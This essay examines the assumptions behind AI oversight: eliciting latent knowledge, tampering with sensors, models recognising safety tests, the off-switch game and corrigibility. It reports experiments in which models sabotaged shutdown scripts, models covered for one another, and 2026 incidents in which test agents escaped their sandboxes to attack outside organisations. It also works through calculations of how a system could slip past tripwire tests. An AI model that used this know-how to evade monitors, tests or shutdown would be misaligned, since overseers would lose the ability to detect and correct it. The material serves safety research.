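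They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques", and they expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be low-stakes. They hope that earlier systems, under careful conditions, could do the alignment research needed for later ones.

The detailed argument covers only the agent in the datacentre. The copy that answers questions talks to developers directly, and Buhl and colleagues say it needs a separate safety case. That case would have to address the possibility of the system persuading or blackmailing researchers, for example into giving it more affordances, but the sketch does not include this part. Cohen raised much the same problem in 2019.

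## Alarms and cameras that the system may be able to see or reach

Developers notice a system's mistakes through instruments such as logs, cameras and test scores, which they usually assume are accurate. When they run tests, they also tend to assume that the system can't tell a test from real use. A system that can reach the instruments might make them inaccurate, but it could recognise a test without reaching them.

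### The diamond in the vault

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a technical report whose main example is a vault that guards a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and a planning program searches for a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people.

Some plans produce good pictures by keeping thieves out, while others let a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The planner compares only the pictures, so it may choose the photograph over keeping thieves out if the photograph is easier to arrange. This can happen even if nobody designed the planner to deceive.

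To predict the picture correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that a photograph will be blocking the camera. ARC calls this latent knowledge, because the AI's calculations depend on it but the pictures don't show it. ELK is the problem of how to train the AI to report it.

People could train the AI by asking whether the diamond is still there and rewarding right answers in cases where they already know the truth, but two ways of answering would do equally well: a "direct translator" reports what the AI has worked out, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. Their answers differ only when the cameras fool people, and in those cases people can't supply the right answer to train on. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, the training doesn't favor either one.

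In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions, ARC set the fairly modest aim of getting honest answers to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the AI knows it. Even so, for every training method ARC had thought of, it could describe a case in which the AI would answer badly despite knowing better. The standard was demanding, since one imaginable counterexample was enough to defeat a proposal, and ARC didn't know whether such cases would come up in practice.

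### Why more cameras may not help

The planner searches for actions that produce good pictures on all the cameras in its model. Adding cameras makes the pictures harder to fake. That would stop an ordinary thief who has only one photograph to put in front of a camera, but a system that can reach every camera may still be able to fake all the pictures.

An extra sensor is much more useful if the system can't reach it or doesn't take it into account. Suppose the owners put a scale under the diamond and never give its readings to the predictor or the planner. A plan that fools the camera with a photograph will leave the scale empty. *Some hacky ELK ideas*, a forum post, suggests that held-back sensors work best when they record a whole kind of data that the system otherwise ignores, and when faking their readings takes separate work. A second camera beside the first doesn't meet these conditions,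 because one photograph could fool both.

The scale becomes less reliable the more the owners use it to choose plans. Suppose one in a thousand of the plans that fool the cameras also fools the scale. If the owners check a single plan, a normal reading is strong evidence that the diamond is safe. But if they throw out every plan that fails and keep searching, ten thousand camera-fooling plans will include about ten that also fool the scale. The scale is then one more sensor that a plan must pass to be chosen.

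The owners could instead make it harder to fake the diamond's presence than to guard it. They might attach a tag containing a secret cryptographic key. The tag would prove its identity by flashing answers to random challenges at the camera, which a photograph can't do. This adds an access assumption, that nobody can extract the key. It also shows only that the tag is still in the vault, since a thief could take the diamond and leave the tag behind.

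### Checking for the normal reason

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes another approach, which starts from cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Researchers would look inside the AI for an explanation of why it predicts a steady picture in these cases. The explanation might be, roughly, that light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change. In a new case, they would check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

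Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but the old explanation, that diamonds tend to stay as they are, no longer applies because the atoms did change. ARC argues that this holds even for a perfect atom-for-atom replica. The picture would then stay the same because someone copied the diamond.

This approach still needs a sensing assumption, because the researchers must start with a set of cases they know to be free of tampering. It also needs a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC didn't yet have, and a way to find explanations for the behaviour of large models. ARC thought there was a good chance that finding them would be impossible. Even an alarm that goes off correctly may not be enough. ARC noted that in some high-stakes situations, a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe.

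*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) turns a version of the problem into a benchmark. Measurement tampering means manipulating several measurements to make it look as if a good result was achieved when it wasn't. If the same measurements also determine the system's reward, it is reward tampering too. The benchmark has four text datasets, in which each example has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. A detector has to separate real successes from faked ones among the examples where every measurement is positive. The paper's methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell well short of perfect detection on some. The paper calls for better benchmarks, and for experiments that train a system to act and then measure its success more directly.

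By 2026, developers were asking a similar question about finished models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that turns a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into plain-language descriptions. A program based on Claude reads these descriptions alongside a transcript and looks for differences from what the model said. In some cases, the model made something up and its activations seemed to represent it as made up. A human simulator would show the same kind of gap between its answers and what it has computed.

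Anthropic didn't consider these findings signs of significant misalignment. They also don't show how common the behaviour is, because most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning. In the 2023 benchmark, the researchers knew which successes were fake, so they could mark a detector right or wrong. Claims about what Mythos 5.1 was representing can't be checked this way, because nobody knows the correct answer.

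### Tripwires

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "tripwires" to mean mechanisms that automatically detect and react to a containment failure or "attempted transgression". He lists them among the ways of controlling what an AI can do, along with boxing it, giving it reasons to cooperate and limiting its abilities. A tripwire can be a diagnostic test that runs without the system's knowledge.

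Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough that people can't control it. Such an AI would have a strong reason to behave well in any test it recognised, so its good results would be very weak evidence of how it would behave when it didn't think it was being tested.

Much of the safety testing companies now do before releasing a model works like a tripwire. Testers invent a situation, such as an agent learning that someone is about to shut it down, and watch what the model does. Bad behaviour can delay or stop the release. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise such tests "evaluation awareness".

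### How often models recognise a test

One way to measure this is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test, as Needham and colleagues did in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored each model by AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The best result was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

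Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated the method in *EvalDetectBench*. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript. The questions included whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone in the real world and whether the person asking already seems to know what a good response looks like. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's closed models, the newest scored highest.

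Part of this may come from recognising a writing style. Every model rated real conversations written by Claude models as more lifelike than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and which model wrote the conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, but this assumes that the model answers honestly. A model could hide its ability to recognise tests by deliberately giving wrong answers.

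Testers can also count how often models mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that a model called Beam mentioned tests about as often in safety testing as in real use, except in one test of attempts to talk it past its safety rules. The report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

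Researchers examine a model's activations to look for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple statistical classifier could use activations to separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. For its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined this kind of classifier with a tool that describes activations in words. After it removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing or monitoring, 7.6% of the model's remaining turns showed awareness of a test, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Of about 2,700 turns of real programming work inside the company, only seven (about 0.3%) showed any awareness.

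Later Anthropic models seem to act fairly often on the recognition that they are being tested. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, a judging program found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is not comparable with Mythos Preview's 7.6%, which counts single turns rather than whole transcripts and uses different criteria.

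### What recognition does to behaviour

That post criticises Anthropic for saying little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A "substantive choice" is sometimes better and sometimes worse than the one the model would have made in real use.

The more familiar worry is that models behave better in tests. Anthropic weakened the internal patterns that an early version of Mythos Preview used to represent being tested, then ran its audits again. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Weakening unrelated patterns had much less effect, so the increase probably wasn't just a side effect of interfering with the model.

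In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

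By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and found that all six did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was about. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring improved its results a great deal, and giving it a false purpose for the test made them much worse.

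The two experiments may be more consistent than they seem. The line in the Fable experiment announced a benchmark and stated that it measured behaviour, which revealed much of the test's purpose. If Hsu and Arnesen are right, revealing the purpose could matter more than announcing the benchmark.

Models can also behave badly because they treat their situation as unreal. Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 took an unauthorised action while seeming to represent its surroundings as fake. This makes a model look worse in a test than it might be in real use. It is dangerous when the model is wrong, as in summer 2026, when models mistook the real internet for a simulation.

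### One hundred tests

How well a tripwire works depends on what the system can sense. Suppose a system misbehaves whenever, and only when, it judges a situation to be real. Its developers give it 100 independent tests, and an alarm sounds if it misbehaves in any of them. If it recognises each test with probability q, the chance that no alarm sounds is q¹⁰⁰.

| Accuracy at recognising each test | Tests it takes for real, on average | Chance that no alarm sounds |
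|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.00003 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.37 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.90 |

At 90% accuracy, the tests are almost certain to catch the system. At 99.9%, they will probably miss it, and the developers would need about 2,300 tests to cut the chance of missing it to 10%. The system's aims, the tests and the alarm are the same in every row, so two people who disagree about whether the tripwire works may just be assuming different values of q.

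The calculation favours the tripwire by assuming that the alarm never misses misbehaviour and that the tests are independent. Real tests often share features, such as invented company names or the same simulated email program. Suppose that all 100 tests share one such feature, and that there is a 90% chance the system has learned that this feature indicates a test. Then the chance that no alarm sounds is at least 90%, and adding more tests of the same kind won't bring it below 90%.

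The system may also be able to choose its own value of q. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) discusses an AI that treats every situation as a test until it is sure that one is real. Such an AI would pass up many real chances to misbehave, but it would hardly ever set off an alarm. The ability to recognise real use is called "deployment awareness".

We can estimate how many real chances the system would still take. Assume that the strength of its evidence that a situation is real follows a bell curve in tests, and that the curve for real use has the same width but a higher average. The AUROC then determines how much the two curves overlap. Suppose the system acts only on evidence so strong that one test in a thousand would produce it. This gives it the 99.9% accuracy in the last row above.

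| AUROC | Where the figure comes from | Real situations in which it would misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | Lowest score found by Li and colleagues | 1.8% |
| 0.89 | Highest score found by Li and colleagues | 8.8% |
| 0.95 | Best score on agent transcripts in 2025 | 22% |

A system no better at telling tests from reality than Claude Opus 4.6 could have a 90% chance of passing all 100 tests and still misbehave in about one in eleven real situations. Nothing suggests that Opus 4.6 behaves this way, and the result depends heavily on the shape of the curves at their extremes, which nobody has measured. Still, a middling AUROC isn't very reassuring. Passing the tests may be enough when the stakes are low, but not when a single mistake could be fatal.

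### More realistic tests

One reply is to make tests that a model can't distinguish from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) does this with real conversations between users and a recent model, after removing details that could identify the users. The researchers keep the start of each conversation, have the new model write the next reply, and check that reply for misbehaviour. Because the users' words are real, they contain none of the signs that would reveal an invented scenario.

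Another model still wrote the earlier replies in the conversation. Li and colleagues tried a similar method, replacing up to the last nine messages of a conversation, but how test-like the result seemed still depended on which model had written the original. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, which is easier for a large company than for an outside researcher. Outsiders can use public collections of conversations, but OpenAI warns that people now use AI quite differently, so older collections may miss current failures.

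A replay can also only include situations that have already come up. A company about to give a model control of laboratory equipment for the first time has no real records of a model with that access. It has to invent the situation, and the model may notice that it isn't real. This is a serious limit, because new access is often what the company needs to test.

*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes keeping information about particular tests and oversight methods out of the text that models learn from. This could well make tests harder to recognise, and Cam says it is technically feasible, though the case for it so far rests mostly on intuition and conceptual argument. The proposal assumes that a capable model couldn't work out the same information from the tests themselves.

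It is also hard to know when a test has become realistic enough. Developers could ask the model, but its answer might not be honest. They could compare how often it mentions tests in the two settings, but it might recognise a test without mentioning it. They can't compare its behaviour directly before release because they don't yet have data from real use.

### Reading the model instead

Another reply is to accept that models will recognise some tests, and to detect when they do from their activations, which has the advantage of not relying on the model to report it. If detection is accurate, developers can discount the results of tests that the model recognised, or weaken the recognition and see how the model's behaviour changes.

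The readings are instruments too, so the first sensing assumption applies to them. Anthropic used two on Mythos Preview, and they agreed only weakly about which transcripts showed awareness. Anthropic also built its classifier from pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair openly stating that the situation was a test. A classifier trained that way might detect the idea of a test in the text but miss a model's private suspicion of one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

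In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research warned that the available remedies for evaluation awareness risk making it less visible instead of less common. If developers trained models until the signs of awareness disappeared, their tests could show an improvement that hadn't happened, much as the cameras in the vault could show a false scene.

Brazilek and Ornament propose instead to make real use look more like a test. An AI that misbehaves only when it is sure a situation is real would then rarely be sure enough to do so. The developers wouldn't need to know whether it had recognised any particular test. But the proposal depends on doubt making a model more careful, and Mythos 5.1 sometimes took unauthorised actions when it seemed to think its surroundings were fake. For a model like that, more doubt could do harm.

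## The off switch, when there is one machine and when there are many copies

An alarm helps only if somebody can act on it, and the most drastic response is to switch the system off. In September 2019, several AI researchers argued in public about whether a machine would let people switch it off. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had shared an article that he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written, arguing that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate.

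Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied with a decision problem. A robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan is to press the button, even if nobody gave it hatred or a survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

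### Coffee, force fields and guard robots

LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once the coffee had arrived. He argued that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, or without a way to add more later. He also said that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that people could build a second machine whose only job was to defeat the first.

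Zador added that people might retaliate against a robot that harmed them, or build armed robots to protect themselves, so harming them might not be its best plan. But an all-powerful robot could simply put a force field around its off switch. Russell called the armed protectors "frankly terrifying" and said he was also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off. He also complained that Zador was changing the problem. In the problem as Russell had defined it, disabling the human was the best plan. Russell was defending an inference whose condition Zador denied, as in Ana and Ben's argument about the build server.

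| | The machine | Its reach | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's example | Has one fixed goal | Can disable the human | One person |
| LeCun | Has safeguards that its designers can revise | Limited by physics and open to attack | Its designers, or a machine built to stop it |
| Zador | Weighs the risk of retaliation | Not enough to be safe from people | Many people, perhaps with guard robots |
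| Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher | Might outgrow attempts to set its goals | Grows as AI becomes more powerful | Its owners, any one of whom might be careless or greedy |

One calculation covers both Russell's case and Zador's. Suppose the human switches the robot off with probability p, and an attempt to disable the human fails with probability r. The robot gets the coffee with probability 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 − r if it attacks, so it attacks whenever r is smaller than p. In Russell's problem, r is zero, while Zador thought it would be high.

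If p is 1% and r is 5%, the robot leaves the human alone. But Zador's deterrent is weakest when somebody needs the switch, because once the human has decided to use it, p is close to 1, and a robot that cares only about coffee will attack even if the attack has a 90% chance of failing.

LeCun's safeguards avoid this by giving the robot other objectives, provided its designers choose them well. Bengio thought the whole disagreement was about whether they could. He guessed that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell would not.

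In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner complained that none of the participants had seen that they needed to specify the task environment before arguing about what a machine would do in it.

### The off-switch game

Russell had already helped to describe a robot that would leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is good for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out its planned action at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait for them to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

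Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot's options are then worth:

- **Acting at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- **Switching itself off:** 0
- **Waiting for a perfectly informed person:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the person will stop the action exactly when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

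People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability q, waiting is worth 10(q − e) and acting is worth 10(2q − 1). The robot therefore prefers waiting only if e, the person's chance of being wrong, is less than 1 − q, the robot's own estimated chance of being wrong if it acts.

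| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which it bypasses the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Bypassing the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is confident and mistaken will also bypass a competent adult. The designers could make the robot less confident, but it becomes less useful if it is less confident than the evidence warrants.

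The robot in the game could disable the switch without penalty but chooses not to, so the switch doesn't have to be out of its reach. But the model assumes that the switch works, that nothing is lost by waiting, and that the person hears about the action before it happens. It also assumes that the robot is trying to benefit the person, which is much of what people hope to achieve by alignment.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another condition, which is that the robot can learn what the person wants only from whether they press the switch. With another source of information, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. An assistant that can read its user's email has such a source.

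In their more detailed model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, someone who wrongly allows 27% of actions worth −10 would allow only about one in 22,000 of those worth −100. That may be reasonable when the person can see what is at stake, but a disastrous plan can be one nobody understands. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors. It describes the original assumptions, which are this model of error and a bell curve for the robot's beliefs, as typically unrealistic.

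### Corrigibility and a preference about lifespan

Nate Soares and colleagues had asked for something broader in 2015, which they called corrigibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists their four requirements. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair safety measures, such as a broken shutdown button, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

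The requirement that the agent repair its shutdown button shows that Soares and colleagues weren't relying on the button being out of the agent's reach. An agent that can repair the button can probably break it too, so they asked how to give the agent the right motives.

They tried to adjust an agent's goals so that it would allow shutdown and otherwise behave as before, but according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an agent that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. A slightly better prospect on either side will end that indifference. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved, in *The shutdown problem* (2024), that agents meeting a few harmless-looking conditions will often interfere with the shutdown button, either by stopping people from pressing it or by getting it pressed, and will accept some cost to do so.

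Thornley also assumes that the agent will have the means to resist shutdown. In a forum post also called *The Shutdown Problem*, he argues that it would be hard to ensure that agents never have those means, and that doing so would sacrifice much of their usefulness, which comes from tools such as web browsers and robot limbs. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training an agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length. If shutdown comes at noon either way, the agent might prefer making five paperclips to making four, but it would have no preference between any run that ends at noon and any run that ends at one o'clock.

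In one of his examples, the agent cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. Resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip now but would probably keep it running for another step.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if it gets another step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

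An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips will resist shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each length of run. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether the run is short or long, so it allows shutdown. It behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when shutdown comes, even though it can.

The proof requires that resisting shutdown leave the agent at least slightly worse off. If resisting has no drawback, the agent has no preference and may choose at random. The bigger difficulty arises when resisting also makes the agent more productive. For example, an agent might be able to copy itself to a faster server, which would make it harder to shut down and let it produce more paperclips at every step. It would then do better by copying itself however long the run lasts, unless another option is equally productive and leaves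 the switch working. Thornley's proof therefore allows the switch to be within the agent's reach, but it requires an environment in which evading the switch brings no side benefits.

Thorstad doubts that the problem is as hard as Thornley's theorems suggest. He argues that a request to shut down is evidence that something has gone wrong, and that an agent that cares at all about human preferences should take it into account. He compares such an agent to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement but drops it when told to. The theorems cover what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop.

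Thorstad also thinks Thornley's method may make agents perform much worse. In one of his examples, an agent collecting coins can press a button that extends the game from two moves to five. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins, while one trained by Thornley's method chooses between the short and long games at random, however many coins the long game offers. Whether the method is worth this loss depends partly on how often real systems resist shutdown.

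### Experiments with a shutdown script and a robot dog

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has run several experiments on whether models resist shutdown. It gave models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would shut down their machine. The models had enough access to interfere with the shutdown. Clark (2025) reported the first results that May in *Import AI 414*. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, its codex-mini in 30, Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three.

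Palisade later tested 13 models. According to ScienceAlert, eight of them interfered at least once in 1,000 trials when they had no instructions about shutdown, and six still did when told to allow shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed shutdown unless told to avoid it.

Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when they weren't told to allow it. Telling them to allow it cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". ScienceAlert reported that moving the basic instruction to the system prompt made most of the models more likely to resist and raised Grok 4's rate to 97%, even though the system prompt is where developers put standing instructions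 and should have given this one more authority.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes an experiment in which a language model steered a robot dog on patrol around a room, using the dog's camera to see. A person could press a red button marked "DOG SHUTDOWN", which would turn the dog off at its next action. After seeing someone press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real dog and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but didn't eliminate it.

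Three out of ten trials is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the experiment's design is more informative than the rate. The button was a physical object, but it worked through software that the model could change. A person who trusts a red button because they can see and touch it may be assuming that the model can't change the code behind it. In Anthropic's robot dog experiment, by contrast, an organiser stopped a runaway robot by grabbing it and switching it off.

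Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less alarming explanation of the maths experiments. Its researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem and so let the shutdown happen. It complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the researchers told the model in advance that it must allow shutdown, it complied in 84%. They then made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths and that the model should keep asking for problems. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there even when they told the model it would be wiped and replaced.

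The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs of each. When the shutdown came only after the maths was finished, all three models complied every time. The researchers concluded that the models had mostly been trying to finish an assigned task under conflicting instructions, and that the test provided little evidence of a survival drive. In a third of the runs where Gemini didn't comply, its written reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This happened in 89% of the failures that came after the advance warning.

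One commenter objected that this was the behaviour Russell and others had predicted. The commenter argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths is doing what the coffee robot does, and that adding an instruction blocks only one of the many harmful things that might help it finish. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a model can protect a task it has just been given without having learned to preserve itself in general, and that the results showed only task protection. I expect both would accept every number in the study, and each is probably right about self-preservation in the sense they mean, but only the general kind would make a model resist shutdown when it has no unfinished task.

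Thorstad adds that the maths task had nothing to do with catastrophe, that Palisade's larger study covered a single task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to infer that future systems will resist shutdown to preserve themselves. They matter less to someone who needs a machine to stop, because a misunderstanding can also keep it running. Clearer instructions help with a confused model, but a switch that the model can't alter works whether the model is confused or has bad aims.

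### When the switch has to reach every copy

The discussion so far has assumed one machine with one off switch. But a popular model runs as many copies at once, and stopping one doesn't stop the others. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can start another copy on suitable hardware.

| Where a copy runs | Who can stop it | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
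| The developer's own servers | The developer | A complete record of what is running |
| Rented servers | The developer or the server's owner | Working controls, or the owner's help |
| A customer's machines, using released weights | The customer | The customer's agreement |
| An unknown machine, using stolen weights | Whoever controls that machine | To find it first |

Thornley's proposal doesn't settle what should happen when an agent has copies. He sets aside the part of corrigibility that concerns creating new agents, and his definition of a run's length assumes one agent with one end point. An agent might be neutral about its own shutdown while its copies keep working.

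A second machine that stops the first, as LeCun proposes, may also be a poor substitute for an off switch if both are AI models, because the second may be reluctant to shut down the first. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) discusses a Berkeley study of "peer-preservation", in which models tended to cover for one another. The models may have picked up human ideas about loyalty, or they may have overextended their safety training and treated deleting another AI as a harm.

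The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. At first, this meant a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, the model itself if the developer controlled it, and all "derivatives" that the developer controlled. Derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software and copies with modest further training.

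The words about control greatly limited the shutdown duty. If a thousand companies downloaded a developer's released weights, the developer could carry out a full shutdown while all thousand copies kept running. A company that spent enough on further training would have become a developer with its own shutdown duty, but one that only ran the model would not. This limit was reasonable, because a developer can't turn off a stranger's computer. But a legislator who took "full shutdown" to mean that the model would stop everywhere would have misunderstood the bill.

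California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024). An earlier version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly analysis, also required operators of large computer clusters to be able to shut down resources used to train an advanced model. That would have given a second party an off switch, though only for training.

The bill also told developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The off-switch game leaves this out by setting the value of switching off at zero. If hospitals and power companies depend on the service, a shutdown does some harm K, and waiting for a perfect judge in the earlier example is worth 6 − 0.4K. Once K reaches 10, a shutdown does at least as much harm as the bad action, so a sensible person has no reason to press the switch, even if it works perfectly. Customers could keep K down by maintaining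 a backup that doesn't rely on the same model.

Russell had raised a related worry in 2019 about Facebook's recommendation system. He said "we cannot switch it off" because it ran inside a corporation built to maximise profit. LeCun answered that the company had changed the system's objective when problems appeared. The two claims are compatible because Russell's "we" meant the public, while LeCun was talking about the company.

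Later state laws concentrate on disclosure. As The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. A developer may well describe a shutdown procedure in its published framework, but SB 53, unlike the vetoed bill, does not require the developer to be able to carry one out.

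## Three test environments in summer 2026

Operators can only switch a system off once they know it is doing something wrong. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI models had attacked real organisations, or tried to, during cybersecurity tests. The activity had gone on for days or months before the testers understood what was happening.

The tests were much alike. An agent had to break into a target machine, usually to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. The testers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full abilities. But their assumptions about access differed.

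| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the testers assumed | Agents could install software packages but couldn't otherwise reach the internet | Agents had no internet access | Agents had internet access and would use it to download tools |
| What was true | Agents could get online through the package service | The internet was open | The internet was open as planned, but some agents used it against outsiders |
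| Dates | 8 to 13 July for the main attack | Between January and July | 25 to 28 July |
| Models | An unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an unreleased research model and an early Opus 4.6 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Scale | About 700 agents joined the attack | Seven runs in four incidents | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |

### The channel OpenAI allowed

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, in what OpenAI called a "highly isolated environment". They could install software packages through a service inside OpenAI's network that fetched the packages from the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online.

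The agents never had direct internet access during OpenAI's test. But the test's safety depended on a stronger assumption, that they couldn't get online through anything else they could reach. In its later technical report, OpenAI accepted that blocking direct access "proved insufficient" when agents could exploit shared services that had their own connections.

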